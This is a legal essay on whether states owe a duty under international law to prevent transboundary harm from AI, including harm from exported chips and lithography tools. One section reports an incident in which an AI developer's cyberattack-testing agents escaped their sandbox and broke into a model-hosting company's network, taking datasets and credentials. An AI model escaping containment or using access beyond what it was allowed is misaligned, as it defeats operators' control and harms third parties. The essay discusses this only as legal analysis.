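An AI system that acts beyond its operators' control may be easier to bring within the Prevention Articles than a deliberate attack. No human decision to cause harm breaks the chain of causation, so the event looks more like an accidental explosion at the weapons store. If such a system ran a power station in B and its errors cut the electricity to hospitals across the border in V, the narrow reading would cover it. If the system worked only through computer networks, the answer would depend on whether a court accepted signals between machines as physical consequences, and no court has ruled on this.

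The broader reading requires knowledge, which is harder to show when the operators themselves were surprised. Coco and Dias argue that a government should know that AI systems can fail in situations they were not trained for. Their example is companies in one state using facial recognition in another, on ethnic groups the software never learned to recognise. This argument may be enough to show knowledge of a familiar kind of failure, but it is weaker for behaviour that nobody had seen before.

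Mass disinformation falls outside the narrow reading because it works by changing what people believe. Under the broader reading, Coco and Dias think that a campaign of AI-assisted falsehoods about an election or a medical treatment can infringe a state's right to be free from intervention and its people's rights to self-determination and health. They also cite a 1936 treaty on broadcasting as one expression of the no-harm principle. Its members agreed to prevent transmissions that incited war or were likely to damage international understanding through false statements. A sceptic could conclude instead that governments needed the treaty because custom did not oblige them to control broadcasts. Intervention in the legal sense also requires coercion, and much disinformation only persuades. The broader reading probably covers a campaign that gives voters the wrong polling date, but probably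 not one that spreads exaggerated stories about a minister.

Neither reading covers job losses. Suppose companies in V dismiss a tenth of the country's office workers because models trained in B can do their work more cheaply. This could harm V far more than a week without hospitals, but the ILC deliberately left out socio-economic effects of this kind. The broader reading excludes them too, because a state has no established right to a particular level of employment. V is in the same position as the countries hurt by a foreign banking collapse in Heathcote's example.

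### The dispute over cyberspace

Much in V's case depends on whether the broader reading is law or only a proposal. Governments have said little about this question for AI, but they have argued about it for years for hacking. A cyberattack can cross a border without any smoke or water crossing it, so this argument is the best available test of whether the rule extends beyond the environment.

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus. In 2021 a second group explained that if a state is aware of such an act, or is notified of one in good faith, other states expect it to take all appropriate and reasonably available steps to detect, investigate and address the situation. UNIDIR notes that this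 does not require a state to monitor everything that happens on its networks.

Both groups called the norm voluntary and non-binding. It also does not clearly cover V's case, because an internationally wrongful act is strictly a breach by a state or an international organisation of its obligations, so a private criminal does not commit one. The 2021 text adds that a state should not permit "another State or non-State actor" to commit such acts, but this does not resolve the difficulty.

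Some governments go further than the UN text. Finland, France and the Netherlands have described due diligence in cyberspace as an obligation as well as a principle, and Romania relies directly on *Corfu Channel*. Argentina and Israel deny that there is a binding rule for cyberspace. The United States has found no state practice that would support a general obligation, and the United Kingdom thinks there is not yet enough practice to support a specific one. New Zealand is not yet convinced that a duty exists, and would limit any such duty to cases where the government actually knew of the malicious activity.

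N resembles the Netherlands, whose government has told its parliament that due diligence is an obligation in cyberspace. A government with that position could hardly argue that the duty is limited to pollution. It could still argue that the duty concerns what hackers do from its territory and does not apply to the export of machines.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, EU member states responded to cyberattacks on hospitals with a collective statement calling on every country to exercise due diligence and act against people who carried out malicious cyber operations from its territory. EU Cyber Direct's *A Health Check-In on International Law* treats the statement as invoking a binding duty. Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, points out that the statement never mentions an obligation. The member states asked only for action "consistent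 with international law".

Kenny makes the most thorough case against a binding duty. He knows of no state that has stopped a cyber operation because it believed the law required it to. Governments do defend their networks, but as a matter of policy. The states with the most advanced capabilities do not accept the duty. In 2021 a separate UN working group, open to all states, could not agree on any wording about due diligence, even as a voluntary norm. States that do accept a duty disagree about how much a government must know, what it must do and how bad the harm must be.

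Kenny also argues that the no-harm rule does not simply carry over to computer networks, because it became custom in environmental law after years of practice in that field. He agrees with McDonald that due diligence always belongs to some other rule, and he reads *Corfu Channel* as a case about ships' right of innocent passage. He adds that a duty covering anything that passes through a state's territory would be hard to define, since even an ordinary email may pass through several countries.

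One of the main works Kenny criticises is *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021), which Coco and de Souza Dias wrote before *'Handle with Care'*. They tried to avoid the dispute over whether cyberspace has a special rule by arguing that international law applies to new technology unless states agree otherwise. On this view, a state already has a patchwork of duties to prevent harm online, the same four that *'Handle with Care'* applies to AI. Kenny replies that the patchwork only looks like a new approach, because its two general duties are the ones whose reach is in dispute.

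Kenny is right that the 2021 article cannot settle the matter by listing those two duties. But his demand for practice specific to cyberspace is also open to question, since courts do not usually require a new custom for each new technology. The ICJ's climate opinion relied on the general duty. Kenny could answer that the climate is part of the environment, so the Court was still applying the rule in the field where it arose.

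The UN reports do not decide the point either. According to the 2021 experts, voluntary norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". A voluntary norm may therefore cover a subject on which the law already binds governments, but the norm does not prove that the law does so. Piernas López (2024), writing after Kenny, considers the principle already a fully valid legal obligation in cyberspace. Because governments are so divided, V could present the broader reading as a serious argument but not as settled law. The ILC's current project on due diligence may eventually narrow the disagreement.

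### The Hugging Face break-in

A break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how much would have to be different before a harmful act by AI became a dispute between states. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services use. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

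Five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and they had left the closed environment meant for the test. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement and had neither ordered nor foreseen what the agents did.

In this case, an American model hacked an American company (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The legal consequences have also been domestic. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states. A public interest law group has also sued OpenAI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

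For the no-harm rule to apply, the damage would first have had to occur in another country. That is easy to imagine, because the agents were working over the internet. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers were helping it check the effects on third parties. If one of those third parties had been a company in France, France would have been a potential victim state and the United States the state of origin.

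The damage would also have had to be worse, or at least of a different kind. Stolen credentials are detectable and expensive to replace, but a court might well doubt that their theft had a significant effect on health, industry or property in another state. It is also unclear whether data counts as property for this purpose. On the narrow reading, France would have to show physical consequences, such as a factory that stopped or a hospital that had to turn patients away. On the broader reading, it would have to identify a right that was violated, most obviously sovereignty, but governments disagree about whether merely entering a computer in another country violates any rule of sovereignty.

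If the agents had shut down a French hospital while looking for something else, France would have a better argument under the Prevention Articles than V has, because nobody would have chosen the target. Calling the agents "rogue" would be a poor defence. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the word distracts from the company's test design and its managers' decisions. France could make the same point about the American government, whose duty would concern how it supervised such tests, not how the software behaved. France would still have to show that American officials could have foreseen the danger, even though OpenAI says that it did not.

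## What risk is enough, and what an exporting state should know

V would face the same problem of foresight as France. Even if the law counts disabled hospitals as harm, the duty to prevent applies only to activities that carried enough risk beforehand. A government breaches that duty only if it knew or should have known of the risk.

### Probability and magnitude together

The Prevention Articles set no minimum probability. Article 2(a) covers a high probability of significant harm and also a low probability of disastrous harm. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that the threshold depends on the "combined effect" of how likely an accident is and how much damage it would do. The Commission took the idea from a 1990 UN code of conduct on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes.

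Suppose one activity has a 30% chance of causing $50 million of damage in V. Its expected loss, the probability multiplied by the damage, is $15 million. A second activity has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so its expected loss is $1 billion. Both risks can qualify under the article. Damage of $50 million is far more than detectable, and although 30% is not obviously a "high" probability, the Commission describes a spectrum between its two poles, so risks between them can also count. The second activity will almost certainly do no damage, but a trillion-dollar loss would be a disaster for nearly any country, and the article covers low probabilities of disaster.

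Expected loss is useful for comparing the two activities, but it is not the legal test. A third activity certain to cost 15 million people in V one dollar each would have the same expected loss as the first, yet a court could easily find that nobody had suffered a real detrimental effect. A formula would also need a cut-off figure and a monetary value for human lives, and the Commission supplied neither. It wanted a threshold high enough that states would not owe these duties for "virtually any activity". It therefore excluded activities that are very unlikely to cause harm and whose harm would be no worse than significant.

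That exclusion is a problem for V because a week without hospitals is significant but perhaps not disastrous, and any one order of chips probably has a very small chance of leading to such an attack. V would therefore want a court to consider T's chip exports as a whole. If each of a hundred orders had an independent 0.3% chance of ending in an attack (an invented figure), the chance of at least one attack would be about 26%. The articles apply to "activities", and the commentary does not settle whether an activity is a single sale or the whole trade. V's reading makes sense where one licensing policy governs all the sales, but no court has adopted it.

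The Commission also treats risk as objective, judging it by what a properly informed observer knew, or ought to have known, when the activity took place. The attack on V's hospitals would not prove that the exports had been risky, because harm can follow from something nobody could have recognised as dangerous. But N could not excuse itself by showing that its officials had underestimated the danger. An activity can also become risky later, as when an earthquake weakens a safe reservoir or new research reveals a flaw in a building material. If N's officials reasonably thought a type of machine harmless in 2015 and still license it in 2026, they have to judge it by what people know in 2026.

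### The mines in the Corfu Channel

The leading case on what a state knew began on 22 October 1946, when two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north from Corfu along the Albanian coast. They followed a channel in Albanian waters that the Royal Navy had swept for mines in 1944 and checked in 1945. Off the Bay of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The other destroyer, the *Volage*, took it in tow and struck a second mine. The International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, lists 45 dead and 42 wounded, though Britain's submission gave 44 dead. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines in the same channel, all of a German type and recently laid.

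Nobody established who had laid the mines. According to the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), Britain hardly pursued the suggestion that Albania had laid them, since Albania had no navy and only a few launches and motor boats. Britain argued instead that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships at the port of Sibenik. The judges held that such a serious charge required more certainty than this evidence provided. Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them.

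The Court held that a state's control over its territory and waters does not by itself show that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But a government in Albania's position cannot simply answer that it knows nothing, and may have to explain how it used the means it had to find out. Exclusive control also keeps the injured state from the evidence, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

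Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Its forces had watched the strait closely since at least May 1946, when a coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers. Shortly before the explosions, the look-out posts were under orders to report every movement to the acting coastal commander. After the British sweep, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not the mines, and opened no inquiry.

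The rest concerned what a look-out could have seen. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and naval experts appointed by the Court estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in view of the look-out posts. The experts tested whether look-outs could have noticed them, using a blacked-out motor ship 27 metres long on a moonless night in January 1949. Observers at one of the posts heard the engine at 1,800 metres and could see the ship up to about 1,900 metres away. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

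Albania therefore had a duty to tell shipping about the minefield and to warn the approaching warships. If the mines were laid the night before the explosions, Albania might have had no time to issue a general notice. But a look-out reported the ships at about one o'clock, almost two hours before the first explosion, and nobody warned them. By eleven votes to five, the Court held Albania responsible for the damage and the deaths. In December 1949 it ordered Albania to pay £843,947 (International Court of Justice, *Corfu Channel (United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v. Albania)*, 1949).

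V could rely on the judgment to ask a court to draw inferences about what N's officials had read and discussed, because only N can open its own licensing files. But a court could not infer that N must have seen the model being trained in the data centre in B. Albania had look-outs above the channel, whereas N has none in B and no right to post any.

V could not go and collect the evidence itself either. Britain said it swept the channel in November partly to secure the mines before somebody removed them. Albania had refused to permit the sweep, and the judges unanimously held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty.

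### Actual and constructive knowledge

The Court found that Albania actually knew about the mines, so it did not need to decide whether a state is also responsible when it only should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. The word "knowingly" in the Court's description of the duty suggests that the duty requires actual knowledge, and New Zealand takes that position for cyberspace.

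For the duty to prevent, the International Law Commission clearly accepts constructive knowledge. Its commentary requires that the state "must know or should have known" that the activity carries a risk of significant harm. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, likewise includes a duty to have known, and like the Court he rejects a presumption of knowledge. (The ICJ used a similar standard in the Bosnian genocide case, where the duty to act began when a state learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk.)

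Without this standard, a government could protect itself by never asking who buys its firms' machines. The Commission rules out that defence by requiring states to identify hazardous activities, learn the relevant facts and keep up with scientific developments for as long as the activity continues. But a state is not answerable for unforeseeable consequences, and "should have known" refers to what reasonable inquiry would have revealed at the time.

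The Commission also quotes Lord Atkin's speech in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), a British case about a bottle of ginger beer that allegedly contained a snail. The manufacturer had sold the bottle to a café and had never dealt with the woman who drank from it, but it still owed her reasonable care. V could therefore argue that intermediate sales are no excuse. N would point out that Lord Atkin limited the duty to people "so closely and directly affected" that one ought to have them in mind. The ginger beer was also supposedly defective when it left the factory, while N's machine works as intended.

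An exporting state might also argue that nobody can predict what an AI model will do. In *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rohit Gupta expects states to rely on the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its outputs, and thinks the argument will probably succeed. He adds that a state would still have to show that it had some domestic regulation in place. The argument is strongest when a model's behaviour surprises everyone, and much weaker in V's case, where a criminal uses a capable model to attack a hospital, because security officials have long expected such attacks.

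### Three levels of knowledge

As of late 2026, governments have access to plenty of evidence that AI can be dangerous, patchy evidence that certain kinds of buyers are risky, and usually no evidence that somebody will misuse a particular shipment.

Most of the exporting governments have acknowledged the general danger. At a British summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union recognised in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and China, expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Taiwan did not sign, but T could hardly plead ignorance for that reason, because the declaration was public and constructive knowledge does not depend on a signature.

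The *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, regularly surveys the research for governments. Its second edition, from February 2026, found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. It also found that experts disagreed deeply about how likely people are to lose control of AI. A court could therefore treat AI-assisted hacking as a known danger and loss of control as a disputed one.

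Developers have also admitted to risks. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain's deputy prime minister used nearly the same words at the UN General Assembly that September (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. In July 2026 OpenAI made its disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in.

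None of this is evidence about the firm in B. General knowledge of the danger could oblige N to study how its exports contribute to it and to decide whether they need a licence. It could not by itself oblige N to refuse a sale, since the same evidence applies to every buyer and most buyers do nothing harmful. The Bletchley declaration is good evidence of what its signatories knew. They did not accept a legal duty to control hardware, however, and the declaration is poor evidence of what they thought the law required.

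A government has to learn that a class of buyers is risky from more specific sources, such as intelligence, licence applications, other governments' restrictions or an earlier diversion case. The American investigation of Megaspeed could put other governments on notice that similar data centre operators deserve a closer look, although an investigation is not a finding. Once a government knows or should know that a class of buyers is risky, V's strongest demand would be that the government require prior authorisation for sales to that class and assess each application. The Commission's articles on authorisation and risk assessment contain both steps.

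The rules on notification fit chip exports less well. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), reproduced in full by the Centre for International Law, require a state whose assessment reveals a risk of significant harm to notify the state likely to be affected and wait up to six months for its response. A government planning a chemical works on a river knows who lives downstream, but an official licensing chips for B cannot know that the victim will be V, because someone can use a model to attack hospitals in almost any country.

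If V has reasonable grounds for concern, Article 11 lets it send N, as the state of origin, a documented request for notification. If N still thinks it owes no notification, it must give documented reasons, and V can then demand consultations. Even if this procedure is not customary law, a well-documented letter from V would make it very hard for N to claim later that it had no reason to look into the buyer.

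Knowledge about a particular shipment creates the strongest duty. If T's intelligence service learns that the firm in B intends to train a model for attacks on hospitals, T's position is close to Albania's in the hours before the explosions. Assuming the no-harm rule covers the export at all, T would have to stop the delivery if it lawfully could, and warn V if it knew that V was the target. Article 17 requires a state to notify others of an emergency "without delay", and even governments that insist on actual knowledge would have trouble denying a duty to warn. If T learns of the plan after delivery, it may be unable to stop the attacks, but it can still give a warning.

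The exporting state's level of knowledge also determines which rule V can use. For the *Corfu Channel* principle, V would normally need evidence about a particular plan, or at least about this buyer. The duty to prevent can begin earlier, when general evidence leads a government to study the problem.

### Precaution and the risk of extinction

Druzin and colleagues believe that the general evidence already creates an obligation to regulate. All three teach law at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Druzin signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They accept that scientists disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, but argue that governments have to act anyway, because a society that waits for proof may get it too late to reverse the damage.

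The legal basis is the precautionary principle. Its best-known form comes from the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, where governments declared that if serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution has since spread from the environment to public health and dangerous technology, and has become a general principle of international law. They apply it through states' duty to protect the right to life, which they say requires a state to keep assessing the risk and to put in place laws on the licensing, operation and supervision of AI development. Relying on a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, they add that the duty extends to threats that arise in a state's territory and endanger people abroad.

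The claim that precaution is a general principle of law is doubtful, and Druzin and colleagues themselves cite several of the authorities against it. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body observed that the principle did not yet have an authoritative formulation outside environmental law, and in 2006 a WTO panel said the debate over its status was unresolved. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea went further in 2011 but found only "a trend" towards making the precautionary approach customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who supports a strong duty of precaution, thinks that general international law confines it to the environment.

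The human rights decisions only partly fill the gap. The UN Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in 2019 in a passage about environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The Inter-American Court was also discussing environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to guard against dangerous activities before anyone dies, but its cases involved dangers that engineers understood, such as those of a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes. The courts of the European Union apply precaution widely to health and consumer safety, but their rulings bind the Netherlands as a matter of EU law and do not create customary international law for other states.

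Druzin and colleagues could reply that they need no free-standing principle if precaution is part of the care that states already owe. The 2011 seabed opinion supports this. The judges held that due diligence requires a state sponsoring a mining contractor to take account of "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. The International Law Commission similarly writes that prevention could involve action "by way of abundant caution" before full scientific certainty exists. This is a better foundation than a general principle, but a narrower one, because precaution then applies only where a duty of prevention already exists. The argument would still need to establish that this duty covers chip exports.

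The other weak premise is that a contested probability is enough. Druzin and colleagues say it is generally agreed that the risk of extinction is not zero, and they cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. But believing that a catastrophe could happen is different from estimating how likely it is. A non-zero probability can't be enough by itself either, because it is hard to name an activity with no chance of contributing to a disaster. The seabed judges required plausible indications, and the EU courts look for serious scientific information.

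Critics add that precaution has drawbacks. John McGinnis, an American law professor, considers the benefits of AI certain and the danger speculative, and would postpone regulation until governments know more. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle who nevertheless supports a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. They also stress that the Rio text refers to cost-effective measures, which requires choosing the cheapest way to reduce the danger but not proving that the benefits exceed the costs.

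This reply works well for modest measures. Article 2(a) already covers a low probability of disaster, and warnings from leading researchers and the companies themselves are at least plausible indications of such a risk. These warnings could justify a duty to investigate, test and supervise, but they give much less support to a duty to stop selling chips, which would impose a large and certain cost based on a disputed estimate.

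Some lawyers read precaution even more weakly, as a principle that permits regulation without requiring it. On that reading, N could cite the danger of AI to defend its export controls against a trade-law complaint, but V could not cite it to demand controls from N. Precaution also would not reverse the burden of proof. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to the treaty but refused to make Uruguay prove that its mill was safe.

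Druzin and colleagues direct their argument mainly at states where companies develop AI, which makes B an easier target than N or T. They also note that AI is code that anyone with enough computing power can run, whereas governments can monitor the manufacture of nuclear weapons. An exporting state could use this to argue that controlling its sales would achieve little. V could answer that computing power is the part of the process that still depends on large shipments of physical goods, which a handful of governments can refuse to license.

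## Whether selling chips abroad is an activity the rule covers

A government that knows of a danger must act on it only if the danger falls within its duty. To show that the duty to prevent covers exports of chips or chipmaking tools, V's lawyers would need an argument with four premises:

1. Firms make and sell the chips and tools under the exporting state's jurisdiction.
2. Their sales contribute to a risk of significant harm in other countries.
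3. The duty to prevent covers such a contribution even when the harmful act happens in another country.
4. States accept this as law.

If all four are true, N and T owed V proper care over the sales that led to the data centre in B. Few lawyers would dispute that a state has jurisdiction over goods still inside its borders, and the sales' contribution to the risk is largely a question of fact. Lawyers disagree mainly about how far the duty extends and whether states have accepted that it extends that far.

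### What a sale adds to the risk

N's toolmaker builds its machines in N and ships them from there. The International Law Commission (2001) treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction, so N has jurisdiction over the machines' manufacture and over their shipment until they cross the border. T has jurisdiction over the chips in the same way.

T's contribution to the risk is easy to see, because the developer in B trained the model on T's chips. N's contribution is more remote, because a lithography machine that prints AI chips can also print chips for phones and cars, and N's toolmaker may not know which chips will end up in a data centre.

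The ICJ's climate opinion helps V on this point. The judges accept that many activities in different states can together create a risk of significant harm, even if each is insignificant alone and each state's share is hard to determine. States must assess these cumulative effects. By analogy, N could not defend itself merely by saying that its machines were one input among hundreds.

But every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the same warming, whereas 99 orders of chips for banks and universities do not make the hundredth order more dangerous. V could answer that plentiful chips make computing power cheaper for everyone, including attackers. That is plausible for the trade as a whole, but a single shipment would barely change the price. The claim that exports contribute to the risk is therefore stronger against a government's general licensing policy than against one sale.

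### The importing state as the state of origin

On the narrow reading of the rule, the duty falls on the state of origin, meaning the state where the hazardous activity takes place. A smelter emits the harmful substance itself, but a chip causes harm only through what someone abroad chooses to run on it. On this reading, the hazardous activity is therefore the training in B, not the manufacture in T or N, so B owes the duty and its suppliers' governments do not.

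A lawyer for N could add that V's argument uses "activity" to mean two different things. One is making and selling the machine, which is under N's jurisdiction but endangers nobody in V. The other is training the model, which may endanger V but happens in B. V needs to identify a single activity that is both dangerous to V and under N's jurisdiction.

The Prevention Articles mostly support N. The International Law Commission makes territory the dominant criterion, although the definition of a state of origin also includes states that have jurisdiction or control over an activity outside their territory. When states have competing claims to jurisdiction over an activity, the state where it takes place prevails. The Commission's main exception is for a foreign ship exercising its right of innocent passage, for which the flag state is responsible instead, and this exception does not fit a data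 centre in B.

In the commentary, "control" refers to a state that exercises authority in fact without having it in law. The Commission's example is South Africa's presence in Namibia after its right to govern there had ended. V might argue that N effectively controls the training because no advanced chips would exist without its machines, but being the only seller of a machine is a different kind of power from exercising authority as a state.

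A practical argument also supports the narrow reading. B is the only state that can inspect the data centre, question its operator and switch it off. If the duty extended to every supplier's government, B might do less, hoping that another government would act.

The commentary gives V a little support. It observes that people can increasingly trace causation through several intermediate links, and treats this as a reason for operators of hazardous activities to take more care. It also says that states with concurrent jurisdiction over an activity must each comply, and act jointly where appropriate. But the links the Commission had in mind were physical, and states with concurrent jurisdiction share authority over one activity, not over successive sales. V would do better to argue that customary law has developed since 2001.

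### Exported oil and gas

The best evidence of such a move is the ICJ's 2025 climate opinion. The ICJ said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to take appropriate action on greenhouse gas emissions, and its examples included fossil fuel production and the granting of exploration licences. An exploration licence leads to emissions only if a company finds oil, gets permission to extract it, and sells it to a customer, often in another country, who burns it. If a government can breach its duty by issuing such a licence, it is hard to argue that only the state where the last step occurs can be responsible.

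The passage does not clearly cover exports. The Court may have been thinking of the emissions that oil production causes in the producing country, which are also large. Oil and gas extraction, for example, is Norway's biggest source of greenhouse gases. The Court described the duty to regulate as covering private actors under a state's jurisdiction. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), the climate lawyer Harro van Asselt notes that the Court did not address extraterritoriality at all.

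Elsewhere in the opinion, the Court said that assessments of individual projects may have to cover "possible downstream effects". Van Asselt reads this as including the burning of the fuel by its final users in other countries. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted to go further. Savaresi and McVey (2025), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, report that their joint declaration would have states account for and redress the downstream consequences of production, licensing and subsidies. V could cite the declaration, but it is also evidence that the Court did not take the stronger position the two judges wanted.

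The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a stronger position three weeks earlier. It said that states should require companies to identify and address climate effects along their entire value chain, including emissions abroad. But that court interprets human rights obligations in the Americas, and only one of the main exporters of chipmaking tools, the United States, is in that region.

A European case helps show how a court might treat an export. In 2016 Norway's petroleum ministry granted private companies ten licences for the Barents Sea. Two environmental organisations challenged the decision, partly because the ministry had not assessed the emissions from burning the exported oil and gas. Norway's Supreme Court upheld the licences in 2020, holding that the government could assess these emissions later, when a company applied to start production. The organisations and six young Norwegians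 then took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which decided *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway* on 28 October 2025.

Norway argued that any link between the licences and harm to the applicants was hypothetical. The companies had by then given up all ten licences. The judges nevertheless found the link close enough, because companies could not extract oil without first getting a licence, even though they also needed further permits and decisions. They held that the assessment for a petroleum production project must at least quantify the expected emissions, including those from combustion abroad. But they unanimously found no violation, since Norwegian law still required a full assessment before production.

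Heri and Jamali (2025), in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, conclude that states can no longer ignore the climate effects of exported fuel because somebody else burns it. They also criticise the court for making the duty almost entirely procedural and letting Norway postpone the assessment. Postponement would be harder to defend for chips. Norway decides again at the production stage, but once T's manufacturer has delivered the chips, T has no further permit to refuse. If T must assess the sale, it has to do so before delivery.

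V could not apply the judgment directly to its own case, though. The court was applying the European Convention on Human Rights, not customary law, and was protecting people in Norway from a danger that also reaches Norway. It has rejected the idea that people abroad can rely on the Convention against a state merely because that state's emissions affect them. Patients in V would have the same difficulty in a claim against N.

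Oil also differs from chips because it does damage when customers use it as intended, and officials can estimate that damage in advance. A group of national human rights institutions told the European court that one discovery of 20 to 65 million barrels could produce roughly 9 to 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most chip buyers will never attack anyone, and nobody can estimate how many attacks 100,000 chips would lead to.

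This difference weakens the case for a duty to refuse sales more than the case for a duty to assess them. The ICJ accepted that states could assess diffuse risks through general procedures that cover a whole type of activity. N and T could assess their chip and tool exports this way, without trying to predict what each buyer will do.

### Exported waste

Hazardous waste provides a clearer example of an exporting state's duty. Kilcoyne (1992) reports in *The Basel Convention* that in the early 1990s the United States produced more than 250 million tons of it a year and exported about 160,000. Disposal at home could cost over $2,000 a ton in some areas, so companies had a strong reason to send their waste to countries with cheaper and often worse facilities.

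The Basel Convention of 1989 restricts trade in hazardous waste. The importing state must consent in writing, and even then the exporting state must stop a shipment if it has reason to believe that the waste will not be managed in an environmentally sound way at its destination. An exporting state that lets such a shipment go breaches its own obligation, even though any spill or poisoned well would be in the importing country.

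V would like a similar rule for chips, under which T must stop a delivery if it has reason to believe that the firm in B will misuse them. "Reason to believe" also fits the standard of constructive knowledge in the Prevention Articles. But waste is dangerous in itself and the exporter often wants to get rid of it, whereas chips are harmless in transit and valuable to most buyers. The Basel rule also mainly protects people in the importing country, while V is a third state whose consent nobody would seek.

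A sceptic would also point out that the duty comes from a treaty. Governments built up such export duties product by product. By 1984, half a dozen American laws required exporters of certain regulated products to notify the importing government or get its consent, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had just issued guidelines on waste shipments (Multinational Monitor, 1984). The Basel Convention followed five years later. Much of this effort would have been unnecessary if customary law had already obliged states to control hazardous exports.

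That inference is only moderately strong, because states often write a treaty to add detail and procedures to a duty they already accept, as they did with climate change. But Basel alone cannot show that such a duty exists for other goods.

### Companies that take hazards abroad

Lawyers have discussed a related question since at least 1991, when Francesco Francioni published an essay asking whether a multinational company's home state, the "state of origin", can be responsible for environmental hazards the company exports. The question became urgent after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, at a plant run by an American company's subsidiary.

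*Transnational Business and Environmental Harm* (Seck 2011) describes the traditional view that a home state has no obligation under environmental law to regulate its companies' operations abroad, and arguably no right to do so. The possible lack of a right makes this view worse for V than a simple denial of the obligation. If a Canadian mine poisons a river in Guatemala, the pollution starts and ends in Guatemala, so on this view no transboundary harm has occurred. Governments and companies also object that home-state regulation would be a form of imperialism and would put their own firms at a disadvantage. Seck criticises the traditional view, and in earlier work she argued that an obligation for home states was emerging. She also notes that the ILC never explicitly dealt with the problem in its work on transboundary harm.

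Human rights law was slightly more open at the time. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted, also date from 2011. According to their commentary, states are not generally required to regulate their companies' activities abroad, but they are not generally prohibited from doing so where they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction.

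Chip exports avoid some of these objections. An export licence applies to goods in N, so N does not have to send inspectors to B or tell its companies how to behave there. When a foreign-owned mine threatens nearby villagers, their own government can at least regulate the mine. V's government cannot protect its patients in this way because it has no authority in B, T or N. It depends entirely on the care other states take, which is the situation the no-harm rule was meant to address.

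V's case is weaker in another respect. A parent company normally controls its subsidiary and can order it to repair a leaking tank, but N's toolmaker has no such control over the firm in B, which is not even its customer. The writing on home states therefore helps V answer the complaint about sovereignty but helps little with the length of the chain.

### Capacity to influence in the Bosnian genocide case

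One ICJ judgment did impose a duty of prevention without any territorial link. In July 1995, during the war in Bosnia, Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia brought a case under the Genocide Convention against the state that later became Serbia. In 2007 the Court held that the massacre was genocide, but that Serbia had neither committed it nor been complicit in it. The Court still held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had breached its obligation to prevent genocide.

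Both sides had assumed that this obligation depended on how much control a state had over the territory. Gattini (2007) argues in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof* that the Court "audaciously" abandoned the territorial link and replaced jurisdiction with a much vaguer test, a state's capacity to influence the perpetrators effectively. The judges said that this capacity depends on the state's distance from the events and the strength of its political and other links with the main actors. International law also limits what the state may do. Belgrade had closer political, military and financial ties with the Bosnian Serbs than any other party to the Convention, and the Court found no evidence that it had used them to prevent the killing.

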